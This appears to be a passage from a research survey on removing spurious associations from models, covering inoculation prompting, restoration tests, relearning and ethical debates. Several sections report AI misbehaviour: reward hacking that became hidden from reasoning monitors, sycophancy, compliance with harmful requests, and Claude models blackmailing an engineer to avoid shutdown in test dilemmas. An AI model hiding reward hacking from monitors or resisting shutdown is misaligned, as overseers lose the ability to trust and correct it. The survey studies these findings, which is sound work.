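| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No, they strengthened the traits | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong |
| Exploiting flawed grading | Moderate | Strong |
| Coding problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic replies | Moderate | Moderate |

A fixed prompt can make k in the formula small, so the wanted trait doesn't carry over either. Wichers and colleagues found k close to 1 in their test on pairs of styles, so its size evidently depends on the model and the prompts.

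Riché and Warncke rephrased the inoculation prompt thousands of ways to reduce the dependence on one sentence. In one experiment on French and playful answers, this restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly. In the emergent misalignment experiments, it usually brought back much of the misalignment too, and for insecure code the benefit disappeared entirely.

They also found that some of the prompts block training in general instead of selecting one trait over another. An instruction to give harmful medical advice, for example, describes everything that a dataset of harmful medical advice teaches, so it leaves the model nothing to learn.

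Riché and Warncke used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and a single training run for each result, so their individual figures are uncertain. They think inoculation is real and mainly affects the targeted trait when it works well, but that published results can overstate how much. The restaurant experiment is less open to this criticism because sentences about the wrong topic were much less effective there and the inoculated model became more accurate on the task.

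Because inoculation depends on context, an inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment*. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a variant that adds clean examples to the training data, to narrow the range of prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour and preserve the wanted traits.

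### Less agreement without correction

Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on maths questions in which the user proposed an answer that was always right. The model became sycophantic, agreeing even with wrong answers. Most, but not all, of the instructions telling it during training that the user was correct, or to behave as if the user were correct, reduced this sycophancy in later tests.

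But a model can stop agreeing without correcting the mistake. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* describes a rebuilt version of the test that distinguishes the two. The researchers tried 16 inoculation prompts in two positions, with four training runs each. When the prompt came after the user's message, agreement with false answers fell by 20.9 percentage points on average and by up to 55.3 points for a single prompt. Yet the model rejected the false answer and supplied the right one in fewer than 0.6% of responses in every condition. It refused the task, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's result.

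The explanation of inoculation suggests this is because an instruction can reduce what the model learns from the data but can't supply a behaviour that the data lacks. In Wichers and colleagues' training set the user was never wrong, so no example showed the user being corrected. With the restaurant reviews, relying less on the tag was enough because each review's text still indicated the right rating.

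### Compliance with harmful requests

Inoculation trains a model on examples in which it receives a bad instruction and follows it, so it could make the model more likely to follow such instructions. Wichers and colleagues found this effect in two of six models. One was Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on code that passed the visible test case without solving the problem. When told to cheat this way, the inoculated version did so more often than the version trained without inoculation.

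The inoculated Qwen 2.5 model also complied more often with harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test unrelated to coding. That result comes from a single training run. On the same test, compliance fell slightly in two other models and did not change significantly in a fourth. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses harmful instructions.

They also saw signs that inoculation weakens with longer training, possibly because the model gradually stops treating the instruction as an instruction. Their experiments covered only fine-tuning on fixed examples. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites work by Wong and colleagues on reinforcement learning, where a model is rewarded for its own attempts. In that work, inoculation only partly prevented the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

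### What the developer has to know

The methods differ most in what they require before training:

| Method | Knowledge needed in advance | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| CAFT | How to recognise the unwanted concept among the model's internal directions | Access to activations, and directions that isolate the concept |
| GRASP | None about the particular feature, but it must dominate the weight change | Access to gradients and an extra round of fine-tuning |
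| Inoculation prompting | What the unwanted behaviour is, precisely enough to describe it | A model that understands the description |

An inoculation prompt's description doesn't always have to be complete. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which a special sequence of characters triggered insecure code. A prompt saying that the assistant was malicious only when it saw "an unusual token" prevented most of the resulting misalignment, though it did not name the sequence. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective. For the restaurant reviews, naming the wrong topic helped little, so the developer had to know that ambiance was the problem.

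With CAFT, a developer can recognise an unwanted association without having predicted it. For example, they might inspect the directions after a trial run and notice one related to crime or violence. This is an advantage for failures like emergent misalignment, which surprised the researchers who discovered it. But the inspection takes considerable human work, and CAFT's developers found that automated interpretation was still less reliable than a person. Tie training requires neither a direction nor a description, though someone still has to recognise equally good responses. For emergent misalignment, CAFT's developers expect that adding examples of good behaviour would probably work better than CAFT, which they recommend when such examples are not available.

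## Testing whether the association is gone or only hidden

A corrected model can score well and still respond to the spurious feature, as Moya, Matlia and colleagues' hotel model did after more training on ties. Accuracy shows only whether a model still makes the error, so researchers look for the association inside the model. They check whether the spurious feature can still be read from the model's activations, and whether the original last layer can still use that feature to produce the wrong answer.

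A network can pass one of these checks and fail the other. For example, its activations may clearly show that an image contains a lake, but this is harmless if the last layer gives that information no weight when classifying the bird as a "waterbird" or "landbird".

### Whether the feature is still readable

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations while the network stays fixed. Lu and Ji trained probes to predict the background separately for landbirds and for waterbirds, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the bird. They did the same for gender in CelebA and for the setting in SpuCoDogs, a dataset in which small dogs are usually indoors and big dogs outdoors.

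They compared ordinary training with seven corrections. One was DFR, which fits a new last layer on balanced data. Another was GroupDRO, the method that Sagawa and colleagues proposed, which trains the whole network on the group with the highest loss instead of on the average:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

A third, JTT, trains a second time with extra weight on the examples that the first network got wrong. The remaining four began as methods for deleting data or classes. They are SCRUB, which Aylapuram and colleagues also tested; NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with a retain term; SalUn, which updates only the parameters most relevant to forgetting; and SSD, which shrinks such parameters. Lu and Ji adapted all four to make the spurious feature harder to predict from the activations within each class.

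The corrections left the feature about as readable as before. On Waterbirds, a linear probe was right 85.0% of the time after ordinary training and 84.6% on average after the corrections. The figures were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs. This is expected for DFR, which doesn't change the layers that produce the activations. It is more surprising for the four unlearning methods, whose stated aim was to make the feature unreadable.

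### A signal behind a threshold

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied a network small enough for them to trace each feature's contribution. It compresses 16 features x into four numbers h and then reconstructs them:

h = Ex

x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In 100 of these networks, two features, A and B, had opposite directions in h. Samanta and colleagues kept E fixed and trained the networks to stop reporting B. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that an input with B gets a higher B score than an input without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

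After this training, AUROC for B was 0.505. Restoring the old value of a single number, B's entry in the bias b, raised it to 0.815. The networks still computed a useful score for B, but the lowered bias kept that score below zero, so ReLU set it to zero.

Replacing ReLU with the absolute value also made the B output larger. But the altered networks responded more strongly to A alone than to B alone, and AUROC fell to 0.159. A larger output is therefore not enough to show that a feature has come back, and the test also needs inputs that lack the feature.

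The result changed when training could also alter E. The length of B's direction in h shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe's score fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes could still detect some information about B, however, so one probe's failure does not prove that a feature is gone. DFR and other last-layer methods keep E fixed, which is the case where the suppressed signal was easiest to recover.

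### The Association Restoration Test

Lu and Ji's Association Restoration Test (ART) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. It amplifies any remaining trace of the spurious feature in the activations and checks whether the original last layer makes the old errors again. The test requires audit images labeled for both bird and background, separate from the images used for the final measurement.

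Let h be the 2,048 activations that enter the last layer, and μ_c the average of h over the audit images of class c. The first step is to find a direction for the background within each class. Lu and Ji subtract the class average and then remove part of what distinguishes the classes from each other:

h̃ = (I − ρP)(h − μ_c)

P projects onto the line joining the two class averages. The default ρ of 0.5 halves the component along that line, which reduces the risk that the direction u_c describes the bird. For waterbirds, u_c is then the average h̃ on water minus the average h̃ on land, scaled to length 1.

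Next comes a check that the direction is more than noise. If m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average positions along u_c, and s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, the separation is

T_c = |m₂ − m₁| / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

ART uses the direction only if T_c exceeds 0.5 and each group has at least 20 audit images. Otherwise it leaves that class unchanged.

The last step moves each test image's activations along the direction for its true class:

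h′ = h + β [u_c · (h − μ_c)] u_c

The default β is 2, which triples the image's distance from the class average along u_c. The original last layer then classifies h′.

Because that layer is linear, the effect on its answer has a simple form. If w is the difference between the two classes' weights, the lead of one class over the other changes by

β (w · u_c) (u_c · (h − μ_c))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "waterbird" has a lead of 1 when the network sees a waterbird on land, with the bird contributing 3 and the background −2. Tripling the background's contribution changes the lead to 3 − 6 = −3, so the network answers "landbird". If a correction had already reduced the background's contribution to −0.5, tripling it would give a lead of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the network would still answer "waterbird". If w · u_c is zero, amplification does not change the lead.

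The formula also shows that ART measures only the net weight that the last layer gives to the background direction. If an offsetting weight like the one in Hakemi and colleagues' single-weight edit cancelled the others exactly along u_c, the network would pass ART with all its old connections in place. When ART does find a restorable association, the background was already influencing the answers, but too weakly to change many of them.

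### Accuracy before and after restoration

The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after amplification, averaged over five training runs:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8% → 4.5% | 36.7% → 13.9% | 33.4% → 2.0% |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3% → 47.3% | 80.6% → 77.9% | 77.4% → 75.2% |
| DFR | 81.3% → 72.1% | 81.7% → 57.2% | 86.0% → 74.6% |
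| GroupDRO | 64.0% → 55.3% | 82.6% → 58.9% | 85.6% → 74.8% |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9% → 10.7% | 81.8% → 46.1% | 70.6% → 34.4% |
| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3% → 8.4% | 57.2% → 24.4% | 55.8% → 10.0% |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6% → 7.8% | 82.8% → 53.9% | 68.0% → 23.6% |
| Adapted SSD | 36.8% → 16.7% | 81.1% → 33.3% | 64.6% → 43.6% |

The CelebA results are the strongest evidence that the test is useful. Before amplification, DFR, GroupDRO and three of the adapted methods scored within two points of one another. Afterwards their scores ranged from 33.3% to 58.9%, so the models had still relied on gender to different degrees despite their similar starting scores. Balanced retraining started with a similar score and lost less than three points.

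Balanced retraining starts from a network that has never trained on the biased data, which probably explains its stability. DFR was less consistent, losing about ten points on Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs but 24.5 on CelebA. It lost 31.8 points, more than any other method, on a set of skin lesion photographs where Lu and Ji had added date stamps mainly to the melanomas.

The four adapted methods did badly nearly everywhere, but Lu and Ji adapted them for this study, so the results may be weak evidence of how well the same ideas could work with more development.

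### How far to trust the test

A fall in worst-group accuracy does not by itself show that a shortcut has returned. When Lu and Ji amplified the direction that separates the two classes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 18.0 points on average. Amplifying ART's direction, which separates the backgrounds, lowered it by 16.5 points. Random directions had almost no effect, but they are a weak control because a random direction among 2,048 dimensions would barely affect anything that the last layer uses.

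ART's direction differs from the class direction in the kind of error it produces. Lu and Ji also report the share of conflicting images that the model classifies according to the shortcut. On Waterbirds, this share rose by 35.5 points along ART's direction and by 2.5 along the class direction.

However, some of these figures cannot be right. With two classes, every error on a conflicting image matches the shortcut's answer, so the shortcut share cannot exceed 100% minus worst-group accuracy. For DFR on Waterbirds after amplification, the limit is 27.9%, but the reported figures imply a share of 55.4%. JTT's figures for SpuCoDogs conflict even before amplification. Its worst-group accuracy of 83.0% limits the share to 17.0%, but the reported share is 31.7%. Most of the other entries are consistent, but the errors affect the measure the argument most depends on.

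The size of the effect depends heavily on β. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points at a β of 0.25 and 32.2 points at a β of 2. Lu and Ji describe the higher value as a stress test and treat a fall of more than 15 points as substantial. No single β separates a working association from a broken one. Tripling can also push activations beyond the range that real photographs produce. If the audit images have the same proportions as the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water, so a waterbird on land is already far from its class average.

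The results also depend on ρ. The average fall on CelebA was 38.7 points without correction for the class direction and 1.9 points with the full correction. These figures fit two explanations. One is that much of the effect comes from amplifying hair colour. The other is that the correction removes some of the association too, since nearly all the blond people in the training data are women and the line between the class averages must therefore partly reflect gender.

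ART's use of true class labels matters less, because choosing each image's direction by the network's predicted class still lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points on Waterbirds (16.5 with true labels), 25.5 on CelebA (32.2) and 18.5 on SpuCoDogs (28.3). An auditor still needs labels for the spurious feature, so ART can't reveal an association that nobody has thought of.

The Waterbirds networks also perform unusually poorly. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 11.8%, compared with 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues and 73.8% for Kirichenko and colleagues with the same architecture. DFR reached 81.3%, well below the 92.9% in Hakemi and colleagues' comparison. Because the ordinarily trained network's accuracy could fall by at most 11.8 points, it could never count as having a restorable shortcut under the 15-point rule, even though it relied on the background more than any other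 network. The CelebA baselines are closer to those in other papers, so the CelebA column is better evidence.

Lu and Ji warn that a network that withstands ART may still fail under a different intervention, such as a nonlinear one or one at another layer.

### How quickly a network relearns

Another test for a hidden association is to train the corrected network further and see how fast the old behaviour returns. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, did this with interpretable two-layer networks. Each network learned to answer "yes" if at least one of several clauses was true. A clause is a set of inputs that must all be on, such as x₆, x₁₀, x₁₁ and x₁₅. The first layer's weights show which neurons detect which clause, so a clause can stand for a concept.

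They erased one clause in three ways. One was gradient ascent on examples of that clause. The task-vector method fine-tuned a copy of the network on the clause and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original. Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data about the other clauses only. Kodama and colleagues then fine-tuned each network until it recognised 80% of the examples of the erased clause, for up to 60 steps. (They call the unit both a step and an epoch.) The table gives the median number of steps for formulas whose clauses have no inputs in common:

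| Erasure method | Fine-tuned on the erased clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned on the other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% did not recover) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% did not recover) |
| Distillation | 17 | None recovered | None recovered |

Quick recovery when a network is retrained on examples of the erased clause is weak evidence that the network had kept it, because those examples would teach the clause anyway. Recovery should be compared with how fast a network that never learned the clause picks it up. The distilled network is close to that baseline, since it started from random weights and was trained on no data about the clause, and it needed 17 steps. The network unlearned with gradient ascent needed about ten fewer.

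Recovery from the other clauses alone is much stronger evidence, because that data contains no information about the erased clause, so whatever came back must already have been in the weights. Gradient ascent and the task vector had barely changed the weights that encode the clause, with a cosine distance of at most 0.017 from the originals (0 means the same direction and 1 means perpendicular). Recovery was easier still when some clauses shared inputs. All the task-vector networks then recovered, after a median of only 6 steps on the other clauses.

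Kodama and colleagues also compared the direction the weights moved during recovery with the direction they moved during erasure. For task vectors, more than nine tenths of the movement was along the same line, a closer match than random drift would produce. Their measure does not distinguish moving back from moving further away, but the weights were presumably moving back, since the lost ability returned.

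The same reasoning applies to spurious associations. Retraining a corrected network on biased data, as Deng and colleagues did with a new last layer, does not separate what the network kept from what it relearns. A clearer test for Waterbirds would fine-tune a corrected network on images in which the background does not predict the label. If its errors on waterbirds on land increased, the association must have survived the correction. The clauses in Kodama and colleagues' networks were part of the task, though, so their results do not show how often a spurious association would return this way.

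### When training targets the test

Any of these tests becomes less informative once developers train a model to pass it. Lu and Ji took the networks corrected with NegGrad+ and retrained the last layer on both ordinary and amplified activations. On SpuCoDogs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 70.6% to 79.2% on ordinary activations and from 34.4% to 74.8% on amplified ones. On CelebA, accuracy on amplified activations rose from 46.1% to 71.1%, but accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 81.8% to 50.6%, so the new last layer passed the test but did the task much worse. Retraining didn't change the earlier layers in either case, so gender and setting could be read from their activations as easily as before.

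Language models provide a similar case. Many of them write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that also put pressure on the written reasoning (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, LessWrong). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

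But features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, a sign that training had left the hacking in place. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as frequent. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the model to mention hacking less.

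Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that a model's test results can also improve because its training covered situations like those in the test. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not take the unethical option. Its rate of misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%.

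Yet training on these dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" without making the model much better in general. The model may have learned to behave well mainly when a situation resembled the test.

A different dataset produced a broader improvement. In it, a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this data matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and the model also did better on an earlier version of the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on the test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and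 later models in situations far from its training data.

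## Who decides which associations are spurious

Lin and colleagues proved that training data alone cannot show which features are spurious, so someone has to decide. Bell and Wang (2024) argue in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what developers or users want. If they are right, removing a spurious association means enforcing someone's choice about how a model should do its task.

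Purely statistical definitions don't avoid the problem. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a way to find shortcuts in text classifiers, counts a label y and an attribute a as spuriously correlated whenever

P(y | a) ≠ P(y)

In Waterbirds, 23% of all training images show waterbirds, but 85% of those with water backgrounds do, so the background counts as spurious under this definition. Webbed feet do too, because they also change the probability that an image shows a waterbird. The definition is useful only if someone has already limited the attribute a to those that shouldn't matter for the classification.

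*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, which introduced GRASP, instead treats a link as spurious if it is unlikely under the pretrained model. For example, a link between all code and hidden malicious intent would count as spurious. But this definition misses unwanted links that are common in the pretraining data, such as the link between nurses and women. In practice, a person inspects the direction that GRASP finds and decides whether to remove it.

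### Five reasons for calling a link spurious

Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers and recorded why each one objected to spurious correlations. Some papers gave several reasons.

| Reason | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The link does not hold in new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful or unfair | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
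| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

The least common reason for calling an association spurious is the standard one in statistics, that neither thing causes the other, for example because a third thing causes both. Such a correlation can still hold in new data. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which both follow the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but someone could use moonlight to predict the tides.

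The other reasons are incomplete until someone specifies a detail. No correlation holds in every possible dataset, so saying that one "does not hold in new data" means little unless researchers specify which data, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely do. Relevance depends on the labels a developer has chosen. One photograph in ImageNet's tench class shows an angler posing with the fish, and the angler counts as irrelevant because ImageNet has no class for anglers or for people in general. Human-likeness is also an uncertain standard, since visual perception varies between societies and developers often want systems that outperform people.

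### When the background is evidence

In Waterbirds the background is supposed to be irrelevant, but people often use backgrounds to recognize objects. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers a photograph for a fifth of a second and asked them to name one marked object. When the object was tiny and the rest of the photograph was hidden, volunteers were right 14% of the time. Showing the whole photograph made their accuracy 4.7 times as high, or about 66%. For the largest objects, it made accuracy only 1.1 times as high. Surroundings can also help people infer what a partly hidden object is, according to the review *Context in object detection* (2025).

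The volunteers also made the kind of mistake that Waterbirds tests for. When Zhang and colleagues pasted objects into mismatched scenes, people did worse than when they saw no surroundings. Current vision models also benefit from context. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) reports that removing the natural background lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points across 35 models. Given only the background, some models named the missing object in their top five guesses for up to about 40% of images.

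A background deserves more weight when the object is less clear. In the Waterbirds training set, water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds. Suppose the two kinds of bird are equally common and a bird's appearance and its background are independent evidence. If a clear view favours "landbird" by 1,000 to 1, a lake in the background reduces the odds to about 53 to 1, so the answer is still "landbird". If a blurred view favours "landbird" by only 2 to 1, the lake changes the odds to 9.5 to 1 in favour of "waterbird".

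For photographs like those in the training set, "waterbird" is then the best answer. But if both kinds of bird were equally common on water, the lake would not be evidence, and "landbird" would be the better answer. A network that weighted the evidence perfectly for the training set would therefore make mistakes on blurred birds in unusual places. Those mistakes lower its worst-group accuracy, a penalty that is appropriate only if the developer wants a network that works when the usual pattern does not hold.

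### When the hospital predicts the disease

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia.

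A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined. But it scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, because identifying the hospital can't help to rank patients within it. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital:

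| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

Making the hospital more informative improved the score at the two training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana. Another network, trained to recognise the hospital itself, was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient. (Bell and Wang attribute the use of this marker to the pneumonia network, but the finding comes from the network that recognised hospitals.)

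The four main senses of "spurious" give different verdicts on the two cases:

| Sense | Background behind a blurred object | Hospital where the X-ray was taken |
|---|---|---|
| Not causal | Spurious, because changing the scenery does not change the object | Spurious as a cause of pneumonia, though illness affects where a patient is scanned |
| Not stable | Not spurious in ordinary photographs, spurious in composites | Not spurious for new patients at the same two hospitals, spurious in Indiana |
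| Not what a person would use | Not spurious | Spurious if the network reads it from a marker, though doctors do consider a patient's history |
| Harmful or unfair | Usually not spurious | Spurious if the network misses pneumonia at hospitals where it is rare |

Zech and colleagues discuss another example that none of these senses fully covers. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Since this treatment is common, the link may hold at many hospitals. But the network could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they don't have a tube yet. The tube is a spurious cue because the diagnosis is meant to find patients who need treatment.

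### Who makes the judgement in practice

One answer is to ask experts. A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) recommends using clinical expertise to flag variables that could not plausibly cause an outcome but may accompany it because of how a hospital works. Experts would flag the metal marker and probably the chest tube.

Often the researchers decide for themselves. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2023), in *Unlearning Spurious Correlations in Chest X-ray Classification*, used a dataset in which every case of viral pneumonia came from a child aged one to five. A network could therefore recognise the category from the growing ends of the bones near the shoulder. They picked two heat maps of where the network was looking, a good one centred on the lungs and chest and a bad one centred elsewhere. Further training then penalised the network by

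max(d_good − d_bad + 1, 0)

where d_good and d_bad measure how far the heat map for each image is from the good and bad examples.

Test accuracy fell from 95% to 90%, while the share of the most highlighted pixels that lay inside the lungs rose only from 32% to 35%. Hagos and colleagues suggest that the original network may have relied on the bones, or that they may have chosen poor examples. The test can't distinguish these explanations because its images come from the same dataset, where the bones predict the label. Hagos and colleagues also concede that the diseases might show in other parts of the body, such as the throat, and call for experts to take part in future evaluations.

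### Three kinds of forgetting

Developers and experts are not the only people with a claim to decide. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, a paper from the AAAI/ACM conference on AI, ethics and society, start from the people whose data, identity or well-being a model affects. They distinguish three things that "unlearning" can mean. The last column of the table extends their distinction to associations:

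| Kind of forgetting | Example from the paper | Closest equivalent for an association |
|---|---|---|
| Never knowing something, or forgetting it exactly | Stability AI retrained its image generator after removing explicit pictures from the data | Training from scratch on data in which the feature does not predict the label |
| Knowing it and forgetting it imperfectly | A developer edits a language model to remove a false accusation of fraud | Correcting a trained network but leaving part of the link |
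| Knowing it and not acting on it | GitHub filters its coding assistant's output to block exact copies of public code | Offsetting the link's effect while leaving it in place |

Aslam and colleagues connect each kind to an idea from the philosophy of knowledge. These ideas are that not knowing something can be better than knowing it, that forgetting harmful information can be a virtue or a duty, and that someone who knows such information can have a responsibility not to use it.

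Researchers justify unlearning by citing privacy, fairness and copyright, but rarely say which moral claim a method is meant to satisfy or whether the people affected would accept the result. Cost and performance often determine the choice instead. When Stability AI retrained its image generator for version 2.0, it removed explicit pictures from the training data but kept the work of artists who had objected, although it could have removed that work too.

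The argument relies on the principle that people can only be obliged to do what they can do. Nobody can demand that a friend forget an embarrassing episode exactly, because the friend can't, but a company can retrain a model. Aslam and colleagues therefore want developers to state which kind of forgetting they aim for and to justify anything weaker than exact forgetting.

They also argue that even perfect suppression may not be enough. Citizens could still object to a government having records of their movements, even if it promised never to use them. This argument applies less well to spurious associations. An applicant whose CV a model marks down because of gender objects to the decision, not to the model's ability to recognise gender. Suppression that never failed would resolve that objection, but the restoration tests show how hard it is to guarantee. The paper lists reducing bias among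 the goals of unlearning, but its main examples concern personal data, explicit images and copying.

### Whether removal can change a model's values

Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, question whether unlearning can correct a model's values. They call value alignment "an emergent property of the model's broader knowledge and capabilities" and conclude that removing particular knowledge is not enough to change it reliably.

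They mostly assert this instead of arguing for it, but their discussion of dangerous capabilities suggests an argument. A capability can arise from many pieces of harmless knowledge, so a model may rebuild it after losing one of them. The same parameters also support several abilities, so deleting knowledge can damage useful abilities or cause the model to compensate in unexpected ways. Values may work similarly. Honesty, for example, depends on how a model combines what it knows about a question, a listener and the consequences of an answer, so removing any particular set of facts would not make a model honest.

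This is a good argument against deleting knowledge to change values, but most methods for removing spurious associations aim to change a link and keep the knowledge. After tie training, a reward model may still be able to detect which response is longer. GRASP is designed to leave a concept in place and limit only new reliance on it. Barez and colleagues include length bias among the problems they discuss under unlearning, and they cite separating out spurious factors as one approach. Their argument has little force against removing arbitrary links, such as the one between an irrelevant date and preferred answers, because the model's other knowledge does not support them.

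The argument applies more strongly to traits with several sources. A model may agree with its users both because raters rewarded agreement and because users often know their own circumstances best. Weakening one of these links would leave the other in place. Inoculation prompting also made a model agree less often with false answers, but the model still almost never supplied the right ones.

Research on emergent misalignment provides evidence on the other side. Blocking a few directions during fine-tuning prevented much of the misbehaviour on unrelated questions, so a broad change in behaviour can depend on a few directions. But these methods stopped a model from acquiring a new disposition, which may be easier than changing an existing one.

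### What a stated task can settle

The strongest reply to Bell and Wang is that a judgement can depend on a purpose and still be right or wrong. Once a developer has stated the task and where the model will operate, whether a feature helps is a factual question. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a proof for squared error. Let h be the model's prediction, y the right answer, and h̄ the average prediction for inputs with the same core features. If the spurious feature adds no information about y once the core features are known, then in deployment

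E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is how much the spurious feature moves the prediction. It can't be negative, so relying on the feature can only add error. Suppose a network gives a duck a 0.9 probability of being a waterbird when the background is a lake and 0.3 when it is a field, and that ducks appear equally often against both. The average squared error is (0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 0.25. If the network always answered with the average, 0.6, the error would be 0.16, so relying on the background adds 0.09.

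But the proof requires the spurious feature to add no information. If birds keep to their usual habitats, the background behind a blurred bird helps identify it, so using the background a little reduces the error. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* acknowledges that some of its features remain partly informative and applies the argument only to the part of their information that stops being valid.

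The reply also works only if someone can describe the setting in advance. A developer might know that a pneumonia detector will serve only two hospitals, but the developer of a general-purpose language model can't list every situation where people will use it. The right answers can also be unclear. Mount Sinai's X-rays counted as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so the association between the hospital and pneumonia may partly reflect how its X-rays were labelled.

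Even a complete description of the task and setting doesn't determine whose errors matter most. Bell and Wang discuss filters for toxic comments. Much online abuse targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group predicts toxicity, and the link is stable. A filter that can't perfectly recognise abuse may therefore lower its average error by using these mentions, but it will also block more harmless posts by and about the people who face the abuse. The equation counts every error equally, so it can't determine whether that is acceptable. Bell and Wang cite a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that groups with different interests, including developers and users, should define the tests that a model must pass. For a toxicity filter, people whose posts it wrongly blocks could then help decide how many such mistakes to allow.

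## Ethical objections to shaping what a model learns

A developer who can decide which associations count as spurious can also remove true ones. Critics have raised this objection mainly against alignment training, which makes a language model follow its developer's intentions and values. They also argue that such training can make a model easier to switch to the opposite values, and that it may wrong the model. Most of them are concerned with refusals, political slant or a model's whole character, so only parts of their arguments apply to a method that stops a network from using background lakes to identify birds.

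### Censorship

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) starts from a common definition of alignment as making AI systems behave "in line with human intentions and values". Alignment methods don't determine whose intentions these are. A government or a company can use the methods to withhold information, which Ball and Hackemann call censorship, or to distort it, which they call manipulation. They count this as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

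The main example given is China, where the internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers train a model to refuse these prompts with the same technique that they use to stop it from explaining how to build a bomb.

Ball and Hackemann compare three stages at which a developer can control a model. The last column adds ways of changing an association at the same stage:

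| Stage | What it requires | Depth of the change | Comparable way to change an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | The whole training pipeline and very large computing resources | Fundamental | Removing or reweighting examples, then training from scratch |
| Further training | The model's weights and moderate to large resources | Persistent, though more training can undo it | Ties, forget sets or a new last layer |
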